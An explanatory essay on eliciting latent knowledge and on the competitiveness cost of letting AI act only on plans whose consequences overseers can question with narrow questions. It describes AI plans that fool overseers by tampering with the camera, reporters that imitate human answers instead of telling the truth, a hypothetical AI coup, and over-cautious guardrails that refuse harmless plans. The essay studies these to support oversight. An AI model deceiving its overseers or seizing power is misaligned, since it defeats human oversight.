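# The competitiveness cost of limiting AI to actions whose consequences overseers can question

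## What does it mean to allow only actions whose consequences overseers can ask about?

Overseeing an AI system becomes difficult once it can find plans that its overseers cannot follow. One proposal for keeping such a system safe allows plans of any complexity, but lets the system act only after overseers have received satisfactory answers to a short list of plain questions about the action's consequences, such as whether the people nearby will be unhurt. The proposal grew out of research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot see for themselves. The restriction could make a system safer and still fail in practice if developers who don't adopt it outcompete those who do.

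### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, explains the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. Inside, a diamond sits on a pedestal. The building has a vast number of sensors and actuators, and no human can operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner lets an AI system control them and watches through a camera.

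The system chooses its actions by search. It uses a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast from the camera footage so far what the camera will show if the system carries out a given sequence of actions. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, people (or a model that imitates their ratings) judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage looks best. A person can follow some of these sequences. Many others are far too complicated to follow, but a person can still check whether the diamond is there at the end of the forecast footage.

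A sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or interferes with the camera, produces the same footage as one that saves the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the scenario with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Ratings of the footage cannot distinguish the trick from the rescue, so the search will tend to find the trick when it is easier to carry out.

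More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan could get around the new sensors too, and because they think a world in which people keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI is already dangerous. Extra data may also be useless to the person who receives it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser range-finder readings to a human, who cannot turn them into shapes and distances as the drone's software can.

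The predictor, however, must represent the trick somewhere in its computation, because it has to account for the photograph to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output on the same network, alongside the predicted video of the pedestal. The reporter draws on the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and answers questions about it in ordinary language, such as "yes" or "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

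### Narrow questions

ARC's proposal depends on the reporter answering only *narrow questions*. A narrow question already means something to the overseer, and anyone who knew what was happening in the world would agree on the right answer. Examples are "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", "Is the camera showing what is in the room?" and "Is the guard alive?" *Narrow elicitation* means getting an AI to answer such questions truthfully from what it knows, without requiring it to teach its overseers new concepts or account for its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, working for people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation would not require that AI to explain germs to them.

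A question can have an unambiguous answer that no human could check, as Mark Xu points out in a comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work. A fake diamond, or tiny machines that filter everything an overseer sees, might fool every human inspection, but the real diamond would still either be in the room or not. The reporter is meant to give the answer in such cases. The ARC side conceded in the same discussion that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", and borderline cases raise further difficulties.

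The model must also know the right answer, a condition the Alignment Research Center includes in its short statement of the problem. If the predictor has not detected the thief, honest reporting will not reveal him.

The natural question about an action is how good its consequences are, which is much more ambitious than a narrow question. Christiano and colleagues put it well outside narrow elicitation, because overseers judging a distant future might need facts that nobody could explain to them and concepts they do not yet have. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether some alien form of life matters morally. They still think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for using powerful AI safely, but that claim needs its own argument.

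### The approval test

In the vault example, the overseers reject the plan if they learn from the answers that the diamond is gone or the camera feed is false. The procedure for this *approval test* might be as follows.

1. The search produces candidate actions, each with the predictor's forecast, and ranks them by the system's objective. In the vault, that is footage of a diamond on its pedestal.
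2. Overseers put the same fixed list of narrow questions to the reporter for every candidate. They word the questions so that "yes" is always the satisfactory answer.
3. The reporter gives each "yes" a probability. Overseers have set a confidence threshold in advance, say 99%. A probability of 99% or more counts as yes, 1% or less counts as no, and anything in between counts as unclear.
4. A candidate passes only if every answer is yes. "No" and "unclear" both rule it out.
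5. The system carries out the highest-ranked candidate that passes. If none does, it takes a *fallback action* that the overseers chose beforehand, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a human.

Suppose a thief has reached the vault door, and the search has found two plans. Plan A moves several thousand actuators in a pattern nobody can understand and ends with the thief locked in a corridor. Plan B lets the thief take the diamond and puts a photograph over the camera lens. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

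| Question | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Will the diamond be on the pedestal in the morning? | 99.6% (yes) | 0.2% (no) |
| Will the camera show what is really in the room? | 99.8% (yes) | 0.1% (no) |
| Will everyone in the building be unhurt? | 99.5% (yes) | 99.7% (yes) |

The forecast footage is the same for both plans, so a search based on footage cannot distinguish between them. Plan A passes the approval test, although no overseer could say how it works, and plan B fails on the first question, without anyone having to discover how the photograph got there. This assumes that the reporter is truthful. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares such a reporter with one that gives whatever answer a person watching the footage would give. The imitator answers "yes" about the diamond whether or not it is there.

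*Abstention* means declining to act or answer, and instead taking the fallback action or asking a human. In the vault example, the AI would abstain if plan A's figure for "everyone unhurt" were 93%, because that is probably fine but counts as unclear.

The more questions overseers ask, the higher the threshold for each must be to keep the same limit on the overall risk of failure. If the reporter's probabilities are accurate, three questions at 99% each leave up to a 3% chance that at least one hoped-for result doesn't happen. To hold that chance to 1% over ten questions, overseers need 99.9% on each, and fewer plans will reach it. A guardrail (a check between a system and its actions) can be cautious enough to reject almost everything. One did so in simulations for *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) because it tended to overestimate harm. The simulated agent seldom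 died but earned little reward.

The fallback action also carries risks. With a thief at the door, doing nothing may well lose the diamond. Some versions of the test ignore this. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a warning, which can block the action, when the probability of harm crosses a fixed threshold, or when harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead measure harm against what abstention would bring. Write $p_a$ for the predicted probability of harm if the system acts and $p_0$ for the probability if it abstains. Their guardrail withholds approval when

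$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. A refusal can then trigger a safe fallback policy. Say that the best plan leaves a 5% chance of losing the diamond and that doing nothing leaves a 60% chance. The left-hand side is about −3.35, so the plan passes at any threshold of zero or above. The 99% rule would reject the same plan and accept the 60% risk. A good deal of what the approval test costs may therefore depend on this choice of comparison, before anyone has argued about which questions to ask.

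Developers have already built similar checks for software agents. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that examines each action before a language-model agent takes it, predicts the resulting state, and decides whether to pass, hold or block the action. A hold triggers a conservative intervention and covers low-confidence cases, among others, so it is similar to "unclear" in the vault example. *SafePred* (2026) also uses predicted states to guard agents that operate a computer. However, DreamGuard's model produces risk scores, which an overseer cannot ask new questions. These systems show that forecasting before acting is practical in software, but they do not test whether plain questions would catch the harms that matter in a plan nobody understands.

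A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or checked a system and those in which it now operates. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a weather-reporting AI's wind gauge jams after training and shows "no wind" from then on. Copying the gauge used to give correct answers but now gives wrong ones.

### Understanding a plan and questioning its results

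The approval test requires that overseers be able to ask what a plan will lead to and receive an answer that means something to them. They do not have to understand the plan or know why the AI prefers it. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's post, Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with a thief who uses some novel technology to take the diamond and hack the camera. Humans might not understand much about the theft even after the AI had tried to explain it, but anyone can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

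This distinction matters for competitiveness because a rule that overseers must understand every plan would exclude plan A along with plan B. Christiano and colleagues consider the option of not building systems that pick incomprehensible plans because of their predicted consequences. They worry that such systems may turn out to be very effective, which would create strong incentives to build them, and that somebody might deploy them despite the risk.

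Explanations could also be expensive. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more to train. A developer who had to pay for explanations in every domain would be at a disadvantage before its system took any action. Narrow elicitation requires only translating certain facts the predictor already has, which should be cheaper, though Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know how to do it reliably.

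The approval test can admit plans of any complexity. It rejects any plan whose important consequences the listed questions don't cover, or about which the reporter's confidence is too low. An *evaluable action* is one whose important consequences overseers can judge using the available narrow questions. People disagree about how many valuable actions are evaluable.

### A rival without the test

ARC set a standard of competitiveness for the reporter. Christiano and colleagues require that a model with question-answering added take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at its original task as the model without it. Meeting that standard would mean that asking the questions adds little computation or time, but the standard doesn't cover what happens when the answer is "no" or "unclear" and the system has to pass over the plan it would otherwise have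 carried out.

A *restricted system* may take only actions that pass the approval test. An *unrestricted system* is identical except that it may take whichever action it predicts will best serve its objective. Both search the same candidate actions with the same predictor, but the restricted system can choose only from those that pass the test. It can therefore do as well as the unrestricted system, but never better, as measured by the predicted value of their shared objective.

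In the vault example, the restricted and unrestricted systems appear to do equally well because both plans promise the same footage, but the unrestricted system's owner may end up with a photograph in place of the diamond. Some of an unrestricted system's apparent lead will come from successes like this, which exist only on camera. When the objective is money, market share or military advantage, and the system actually obtains it, the lead may be real, regardless of what happened to bystanders. The *competitiveness cost* is the performance, speed or influence that a restricted system loses relative to a rival running the same predictor without the restriction.

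## Where could a restricted system lose ground, and how large could the loss be?

Writers on AI safety have several ways of measuring how far a restricted system falls behind its unrestricted rival, and the size of the gap depends partly on the measure.

### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is what developers give up to make sure an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people want) instead of building one that isn't. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If alignment removed all of the system's performance, developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and no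 benefit from AI. *Alignment Tax* places the likely case between these extremes and reports that Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can make it small enough that developers will accept it.

The loss of competitiveness from the approval test is one part of the total burden. It doesn't include the work of inventing a truthful reporter, which someone might do once for everyone.

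*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build a system in the proposed way without losing its whole lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI to do. The approval test mostly threatens performance, because it operates after training, but checks can also delay training. In one proposal Hubinger reviews, a person assisted by an earlier version of the model inspects the new version for deception. He notes that this could become uncompetitive if models hardly ever passed. He also rejects doing nothing, which is quite safe but doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway. An approval test that refused every plan and defaulted to inaction would have the same result.

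*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes between performance, cost and date. A system can perform as well as its rivals and still lose because it costs more to build or run, or because it arrives too late.

The Alignment Research Center's standard is that question-answering should require little extra computation and reduce a model's performance only slightly. The standard compares the model with what Christiano and colleagues call the "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would get by training for the task alone. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own computation, so that it became a smaller share of the total as models grew.

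The size of the loss also depends on which rival the restricted system is compared with. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes solving alignment from "fully competitive safety", which would mean scaling up AI as competitively as extremely incautious actors do. Comparing a restricted system with an otherwise identical unrestricted one sets a similarly demanding standard, because the unrestricted system never turns down a profitable action on safety grounds. Real rivals have to obey laws and keep their customers, so the loss measured against them may be smaller.

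### The cost of one decision

Let $C$ be the candidate actions that the search has found, including the fallback action $f$, which is open to both systems. Let $P$ be the candidates that pass the approval test, and $V(a)$ the predicted value of action $a$ for the objective that the two systems share. The average cost of the restriction per decision is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in C}V(a)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in P\cup\{f\}}V(a)\right].$$

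The restricted system's loss is the expected value of the best candidate action minus that of the best candidate it may use. If the best candidate passes, the loss is zero. If no candidate passes, the system uses the fallback, and the loss is the difference in expected value between the best candidate and the fallback.

$V$ here is value as the rival counts it. Suppose one plan earns its operator 100 and does 60 worth of harm to bystanders, while another earns 80 and harms nobody. Refusing the harmful plan costs the operator 20. Net of harm, the harmful plan is worth 40 and the harmless one 80, so the refusal leaves the world 40 better off. That gain of 40 is relevant to whether the approval test is worth having, but the loss of 20 is relevant to whether the restricted system will keep up, because a rival that takes the harmful plan has 100 to spend next year, regardless of who bore the harm.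 If the harm also costs the operator money through lawsuits or lost customers, that cost belongs in $V$ and reduces the rival's advantage.

A loss of value is hard to compare across tasks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to make up for it. If the model must attempt every task twice and keep the better result to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. The same measure works for the approval test, as long as more searching would help.

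### Five sources of loss

Some valuable actions have consequences that overseers can't judge with any question available to them. For example, a system that runs a school might find a teaching method whose main benefit is that pupils grow up with better judgement. Overseers can ask whether the pupils are safe and whether they can read. But whether the pupils' judgement is better isn't a narrow question, because two people who knew everything about them might still disagree, so the method doesn't pass.

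A restricted system also loses ground through false refusals, in which the test rejects a harmless plan. This would happen to Plan A in the vault if the reporter's probability that everyone would be unhurt were only 93%. Similarly, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, which Leike counts as a performance tax. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and spread more widely, though he warns that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways. A harmless plan can fail the test because the answers are too uncertain or because the questions don't cover it. A more accurate reporter would fix only the first problem, so it would help with Plan A but not with the school.

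A poor fallback increases the loss from each refusal. Suppose the best plan is always worth 100, and the test refuses every candidate in one decision out of ten. If the fallback is worth nothing, the average loss is 10 per decision. If the fallback is worth 80, because the system can call a competent guard, the average loss under the same test is 2.

Answers also take time and computing. Asking ten questions about each of 100 candidates takes 1,000 answers per decision. Overseers can avoid most of that by starting with the highest-ranked candidate and stopping at the first that passes. If a random half of the candidates would pass, overseers will question about two on average, which takes 20 answers. If the ten highest-ranked candidates fail and the eleventh passes, they will need 110. That many short answers may take a machine little time or computing. The delay could be much longer if a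 person has to read them, and a thief the plan was meant to stop may have left by then.

Losses compound when a system reinvests what it gains. A restricted system that earns slightly less this year has less to invest next year, so a small shortfall per decision can grow into a large difference in influence.

### Which actions the test refuses

The share of actions that the approval test refuses is a poor measure of how much value is lost. Suppose that the search finds 100 candidates whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of them is worth 0.990 on average. If the test passes half of the candidates at random, the best of the remaining 50 is worth 0.980 on average, a loss of about 1%. A rule that refuses only the candidates worth more than 0.9 removes about ten, but it lowers the best permitted value to about 0.89, a loss of 10%.

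The loss also depends on how far the best candidates stand above the rest. The values of business ventures and scientific projects may be spread less evenly and more like a *Pareto distribution*, in which a few outcomes are enormously larger than most. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, doubling any threshold leaves about a third as many candidates above it. If the smallest possible value is 1, the best of 100 candidates is worth about 58 on average, and the best of 50 about 36. Letting only a random half of the 100 candidates pass therefore reduces the average value of the best one by about 37%.

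| What the test refuses | Spread of values | Best value without the test | Best value with the test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, at random | Even, 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 1% |
| Everything above 0.9 | Even, 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.89 | 10% |
| Half, at random | Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 58 | 36 | 37% |
| The most valuable tenth | Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 58 | 4.4 | 92% |

These are illustrations, and nobody knows which row is closest to the decisions that a powerful AI system would face. The loss depends on whether the test refuses the best actions and how extreme their values are, so a test that refuses a tenth of all actions may cause a much larger loss than one that refuses half. Losses also vary widely around the averages by chance. When the test refuses half at random, the best candidate passes half of the time and the system loses nothing. In the Pareto case, when the best candidate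 fails, the system loses about 43 on average, out of an average best value of 58.

If the test refuses half of all candidates at random, the restricted system can close the gap by searching 200 candidates where its rival searches 100, since about 100 will pass. By Leike's measure, the tax is then 100% of the cost of searching, which might be a small part of the cost of the whole operation. But if the test refuses everything worth more than 0.9, no amount of searching will close the gap.

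Kokotajlo raises a similar worry about any plan to have aligned AI compete with unaligned AI, since at least one unaligned system will act unethically and gain something by it. He finds it plausible that the gains are small, in which case they would matter only where competition on cost and performance was extremely intense. He is in effect guessing that a careful system would seldom refuse the most valuable actions. That may well be right for most of commerce, but it is harder to believe of war or politics, where a good plan can consist entirely of deceiving an opponent.

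### Steady growth and single moves

Suppose two parties start with equal resources and reinvest everything they gain, and each grows at a rate proportional to the value of the best action it is allowed to take. The unrestricted party grows at 20% a year. If the restricted party loses 10% of the value of every decision, it grows at 18%. After ten years, the unrestricted party holds about 54% of their combined resources and the restricted party about 46%. After fifty years, the split is about 70% to 30%.

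A restricted party with 46% of the total still has plenty of influence, and ten years is a long time to improve the questions or agree on rules. Of the other losses in the table, a loss of 1% per decision leaves the restricted party with 49.6% after ten years, and a loss of 37% leaves it with about 35%. Faster growth makes a loss matter sooner. If the unrestricted party doubled its resources every year and the restricted party grew by 90%, which is again a tenth less, the split after ten years would be about 63% to 37%.

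A small disadvantage may lose customers faster than this arithmetic implies. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive for companies selling access to language models, because their customers can easily switch suppliers and would tend to leave one that charged 10% more. But he also notes that alignment work has sometimes improved a model's scores and made it more attractive to customers. The approval test can't raise performance, but it could still attract customers who would pay for the assurance.

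Some uses of AI can tolerate far larger losses. Leike's example is alignment research, where developers ought to share results and the system doing the work has no direct competitor. If the computing for this research would normally cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might accept. He adds the condition that the tax on the next generation of systems must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will compound.

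Kokotajlo contrasts two futures. In one, AI systems gradually take over the economy over several decades, the designs with the best combination of performance and cost come to dominate, and arriving first hardly matters. In the other, a single system or laboratory improves so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose in that future if the system took 100 days longer to build. A restricted system could survive the gradual contest with a modest loss per decision, but in the sudden one its developers would have to worry about how long it took to make the reporter trustworthy and settle on the questions.

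He applies the same contrast to *impact regularization*, designing AI systems to avoid large effects on the world. He suspects that this would be a severe handicap in a struggle between powerful factions, because advisers to world leaders need to have an impact, but not a great one in a gradually changing economy. These are quick judgements. The approval test is looser than impact regularization, since it permits an action with enormous effects as long as the answers are satisfactory, so it should be at least somewhat less of a handicap in such a struggle.

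When a single move decides a contest, the average loss is a poor guide to how often the restricted system will lose. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with evenly spread values and a test that refuses half at random, the restricted system's best permitted move is only 1% worse on average. But the test refuses the best move half of the time, and an unrestricted rival with the same candidates can still make it. If the slightest edge is enough to win, the restricted system ties half of these contests and loses the other half.

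## Why might a few ordinary questions be enough to stay competitive?

A restricted system is at the greatest disadvantage when its best plans fail the approval test. Christiano and colleagues give a reason to think this would be uncommon in a contest over the long-run future, where good plans are mostly ways of gaining resources. People can check whether the resources are theirs and whether anyone was harmed, even if they don't know how the plan works or what they will eventually want to use the resources for.

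### The argument in outline

*Flexible resources* are things like money, energy and computing power, which their owners can use in many ways. Holding them has *option value*, the worth of keeping future choices open. Christiano and colleagues make their argument across several appendices, and it is roughly as follows.

1. Overseers can already judge, using narrow questions, whether a plan keeps people safe and leaves them with flexible resources.
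2. Hard questions about what is valuable can wait for wiser people in the future, as long as people survive and can still act on their conclusions.
3. An unaligned rival that wants to shape the distant future must also gather flexible resources first, whatever it finally wants.
4. An AI as able as the rival can find similar plans and carry them out on people's behalf.

If all of this is right, an AI whose overseers ask only narrow questions can still gain about as much influence as an unaligned one.

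Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately silly AI called Cakey, which is trained by baking cakes and being scored from 1 to 10 on how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. The coup has little to do with baking, but power is useful for almost any goal. The researchers hope to give another AI the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, and to score its plans by whether they keep people safe, keep options open and leave the final decisions to future people.

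They expect it to be clear whether people are safe while things are going well. If it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so overseers can reject the plan without a precise answer.

A restricted system can't adopt a teaching method that improves pupils' judgement, but it can keep the pupils safe and the school solvent until people decide what good judgement is. The method should then count as a delayed benefit rather than a lost one, although this year's pupils still miss out.

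Christiano's earlier essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* draws a related distinction. An ambitious learner tries to work out everything a person ultimately values. A narrow one learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It doesn't replace those goals with very different ones that it predicts would serve the person better in the long run.

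### From tomorrow's meals to the distant future

The approval test rules out some plans, but the system still needs a way to rank the plans that pass. In the vault, it ranked them by how good the footage looked. An AI that acts on a larger scale needs a better objective, and nobody can write down what a good future would contain. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of *indirect normativity* that works by delegation. Indirect normativity means describing a process for finding out what is good and having the AI aim at whatever that process would conclude.

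1. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to its own possible world. Those worlds contain people to whom today's overseer could hand over decisions, such as the overseer as she would be tomorrow.
2. The overseer asks narrow questions about what happens to each of these people over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most trust to decide. By default this is a near-future version of herself, but she can pick somebody wiser, or somebody else if she is about to die.
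3. That person picks a delegate from the same set of worlds, also by asking questions. Since she doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict whom she would pick.
4. The process repeats for a long time, and the delegates gradually learn more and form opinions about the distant future.
5. The AI scores each action it could take today by how much it predicts the last delegate would like it, and takes the one with the highest score.

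In symbols, let $H_0$ be today's overseer, $D$ the set of possible delegates, and $u_h(g)$ how much person $h$ would like to hand over to person $g$. Each delegate is then

$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{g\in D}\,u_{H_t}(g),$$

and after $T$ rounds the AI takes the action that it predicts $H_T$ would like best. This is the simple version, in which every action has one certain result. In reality each delegate would have to choose between probability distributions over successors.

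Christiano and colleagues illustrate the first round with an AI that is deciding whether to lock a door. The overseer, Ana, compares two versions of herself tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door tonight and one if it doesn't. The AI tells her that both are unhurt, but that the one with the unlocked door has missed a meal. Ana prefers to delegate to the version who has eaten, so the Ana behind the locked door becomes $H_1$. She chooses without trying to work out how the door will affect the next century.

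For the second round, suppose $H_1$ has two possible successors. In one world the AI opens the door at breakfast, and in the other it keeps the door locked all day. Both successors have eaten and still have their savings, but only one can leave the house. The AI predicts that $H_1$ would ask about this and choose the Ana who can leave, who becomes $H_2$. If the successors also differed in wealth, $H_1$ would probably favour the richer one, even without knowing what the money was for. The procedure can therefore reward an AI for gathering flexible resources before anyone has decided how to use them.

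A later delegate may wish that the AI had acted differently earlier. If $H_1$ finds no food in the house for the second night, she would rather the AI had gone shopping before locking the door. The AI should consider this tonight, while it can still shop. Christiano and colleagues say that using such information complicates the procedure considerably. They offer the scheme to illustrate why narrow questions may suffice, and don't claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

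Small mistakes in choosing delegates could add up over thousands of rounds. Their reply is that people already live this way, since everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow. They concede that it isn't at all clear this process leads somewhere good, but they think the question is much the same without AI. Their main priority is ensuring that people who change slowly and carefully can stay competitive as they do.

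The AI also has to predict a long chain of people. Christiano and colleagues think it only has to understand that people far along the chain would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, and then keep people safe and hold resources for them. They don't expect it to know in any detail what those people will think. An unaligned AI faces a similar problem, because it must gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for further copies. The restricted AI's extra work is to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

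### The assumptions behind delegation

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions on which the proposal depends:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complex plans to gain flexible influence and preserve option value.
- People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future people work out what is good. Meanwhile the systems look after the basics according to current moral views, and doing so is compatible with acquiring resources.
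- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people involved are basically reasonable, and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

The assumptions about safety and waiting are the ones that bear directly on competitiveness. Together they are roughly what Christiano calls *strategy stealing*.

### Copying a rival's strategy

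The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a guaranteed winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move, then use the same strategy and win too. Since both players can't win, the second player has no such strategy.

*Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* applies the idea of copying to a contest among many players. Each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total of shares among the players. The game is symmetric, meaning the rules favour no player over another. For any whole number $k$ greater than 1, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players can secure an expected $(k-1)/k$ of the shares if it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

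If nine of twelve players cooperate against the other three, they can split into three teams of three, each independently choosing its actions by the same method as the rivals. That makes four equal teams playing the same way, so each can expect a quarter of the shares, and the nine together can expect three quarters. They don't need to coordinate better than their rivals or know more about which resources will turn out to matter.

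A minority has no such assurance. *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* describes a game in which only the players who name the most popular option get anything. A majority can agree on a randomly chosen option and take nearly everything. Even a majority may not be able to count on its proportional share. In some games, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the shares. The theorem therefore does little to reassure one careful developer among several careless ones.

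Copying is also harder outside a game. The best way to gather resources depends on where a system is and what it already has, so a restricted system would have to copy how its rival plans based on its circumstances. *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* leaves open how to do that.

The theorem also assumes that the majority can do anything the minority can. Overseers of a restricted system have deliberately given up some of those options. If the three rivals get their shares by blackmail, and the overseers of the other nine reject blackmail, the nine need another method that is equally effective.

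Christiano assumes that a suitable method usually exists. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Under this assumption, if unaligned AI started with 1% of the world's resources and people with 99%, people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence. Strategies for making money should be the easiest to copy, because an aligned AI can use them too and pay the proceeds into its owners' account.

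Christiano treats this as a plausible default, though he has no proof of it, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that aligning AI may be too hard. If people can build a clever AI but can't make it work for them, building one is a good strategy only for someone who already shares its goals.

Other failures arise because people are fragile. A rival that doesn't need air or food can threaten people who do, and protecting them may take a lot of resources. A skilled persuader might change what people want, while an AI with a fixed goal would be harder to persuade. A reckless rival might risk destroying everything when people would refuse to. Rivals with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier than people do to agree on a compromise and act together.

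People also care about things other than the distant future. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources invests all of them in long-term influence, while people with the other 99% invest a tenth of theirs. The AI has made about 9% of the total investment and could end up with a similar share of the influence. In the discussion under the post, Christiano adds that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

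### Judging results and leaving the method to the AI

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai suspected him of assuming very narrow goals when arguing that an AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it would be competitive. An AI that only schedules appointments won't keep up with one that is building an industrial empire. Christiano replied that he had intended narrow value learning as a step in training more capable systems, not as a design for the AI that people would finally deploy. That AI would receive an instruction more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits", and it would work out for itself whether to start a car company.

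The restriction puts an AI at little disadvantage only if it means that overseers judge results and leave the method to the AI. Suppose a rival designs a factory too complicated for anyone to understand. A restricted system couldn't build a similar one if overseers had to understand every step. Under the approval test, it could build the factory if overseers got satisfactory answers about what it would make, who would control it and whether anyone would be hurt during construction or afterwards. Christiano and colleagues imagine such a factory in Tanzania and worry that people couldn't tell whether it was making tiny drones to kill everyone.

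In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Mark Xu says the world might become strange much faster than people can make sense of it. Most of the economy could become strange in this way while people's own surroundings stayed familiar. Overseers could then use narrow questions to reward AI systems for giving people surroundings they understood, where they could think about what they wanted.

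### Which parts depend on facts about the world

Whether people's basic needs conflict with gathering resources is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how the resources required to meet those needs grow. Suppose two parties start with equal resources and grow by 20% a year, but the restricted party also spends resources to keep people safe. If it spends 5% of its starting resources at the end of every year, its share of their combined resources falls to about 44% after ten years and about 43% after fifty. The share barely falls after the first decade because the amount spent stays fixed while the party grows. But if the party spends 5% of what it held at the start of each year, it grows by only 15% a year, and its share falls to about 40% after ten years and 11% after fifty.

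Feeding people is probably closer to a fixed cost. Defending them against a hostile rival looks more like a growing cost, because a richer attacker is usually more expensive to hold off. The argument is therefore stronger for peaceful economic competition than for war. A rival that can cheaply threaten everybody's food or air could force a restricted system to spend heavily on defence or give way.

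Whether waiting is acceptable depends partly on values. For instance, someone who thinks current moral views permit a terrible wrong to animals may not agree that AI systems should look after the basics according to those views for a century while people reflect. Waiting also works badly when an opportunity won't come back.

The claim that a rival must gather flexible resources could be wrong in some cases. Christiano mentions a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might favour one set of values without giving anyone resources that others could copy or use. If no AI can gain much influence over the distant future, Christiano and colleagues are content for the aligned AI to focus on nearer concerns. They want it to plan far ahead only because it might face a rival that does.

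Their argument is also about long-run influence, so it doesn't show that a company can keep its customers this year. If a rival's school can use a teaching method that the approval test rejects, parents may prefer that school now. Humanity might lose little by waiting to find out which method is better, but the restricted school could close in the meantime.

A few ordinary questions are enough only if the restricted system is as able as its unaligned rivals. A system can be very good at raising profits and much worse at keeping people safe and in control of the profits. *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* proposes a measure that could detect such a gap by comparing a model with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of all possible policies for some goal, giving simpler policies more weight. If a model does as well as a quantilizer with $q=q^*$,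 its optimization power for that goal is $-\log_2 q^*$. A model that matched a random pick from the best thousandth of policies would score about 10. If training produced systems that scored 30 at making money but only 20 at making money while keeping people safe and in control, an unaligned rival would have a large advantage even if the approval test rejected nothing.

### Asking what people would say

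The delegation procedure requires more of an AI than the SmartVault did. Only today's overseer can answer questions. For every later delegate, the AI must predict the answers they would give in circumstances that may never arise. For example, it might have to predict what Ana would say next week if it took one action now and another on Thursday. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this is reasonable to ask. They think it may be possible because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such alternatives at least implicitly.

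The doubt is serious because narrow elicitation can only recover what the AI knows. The SmartVault's predictor had to account for the photograph, but an AI may have no comparable reason to work out how Ana would answer a question nobody will ever ask her.

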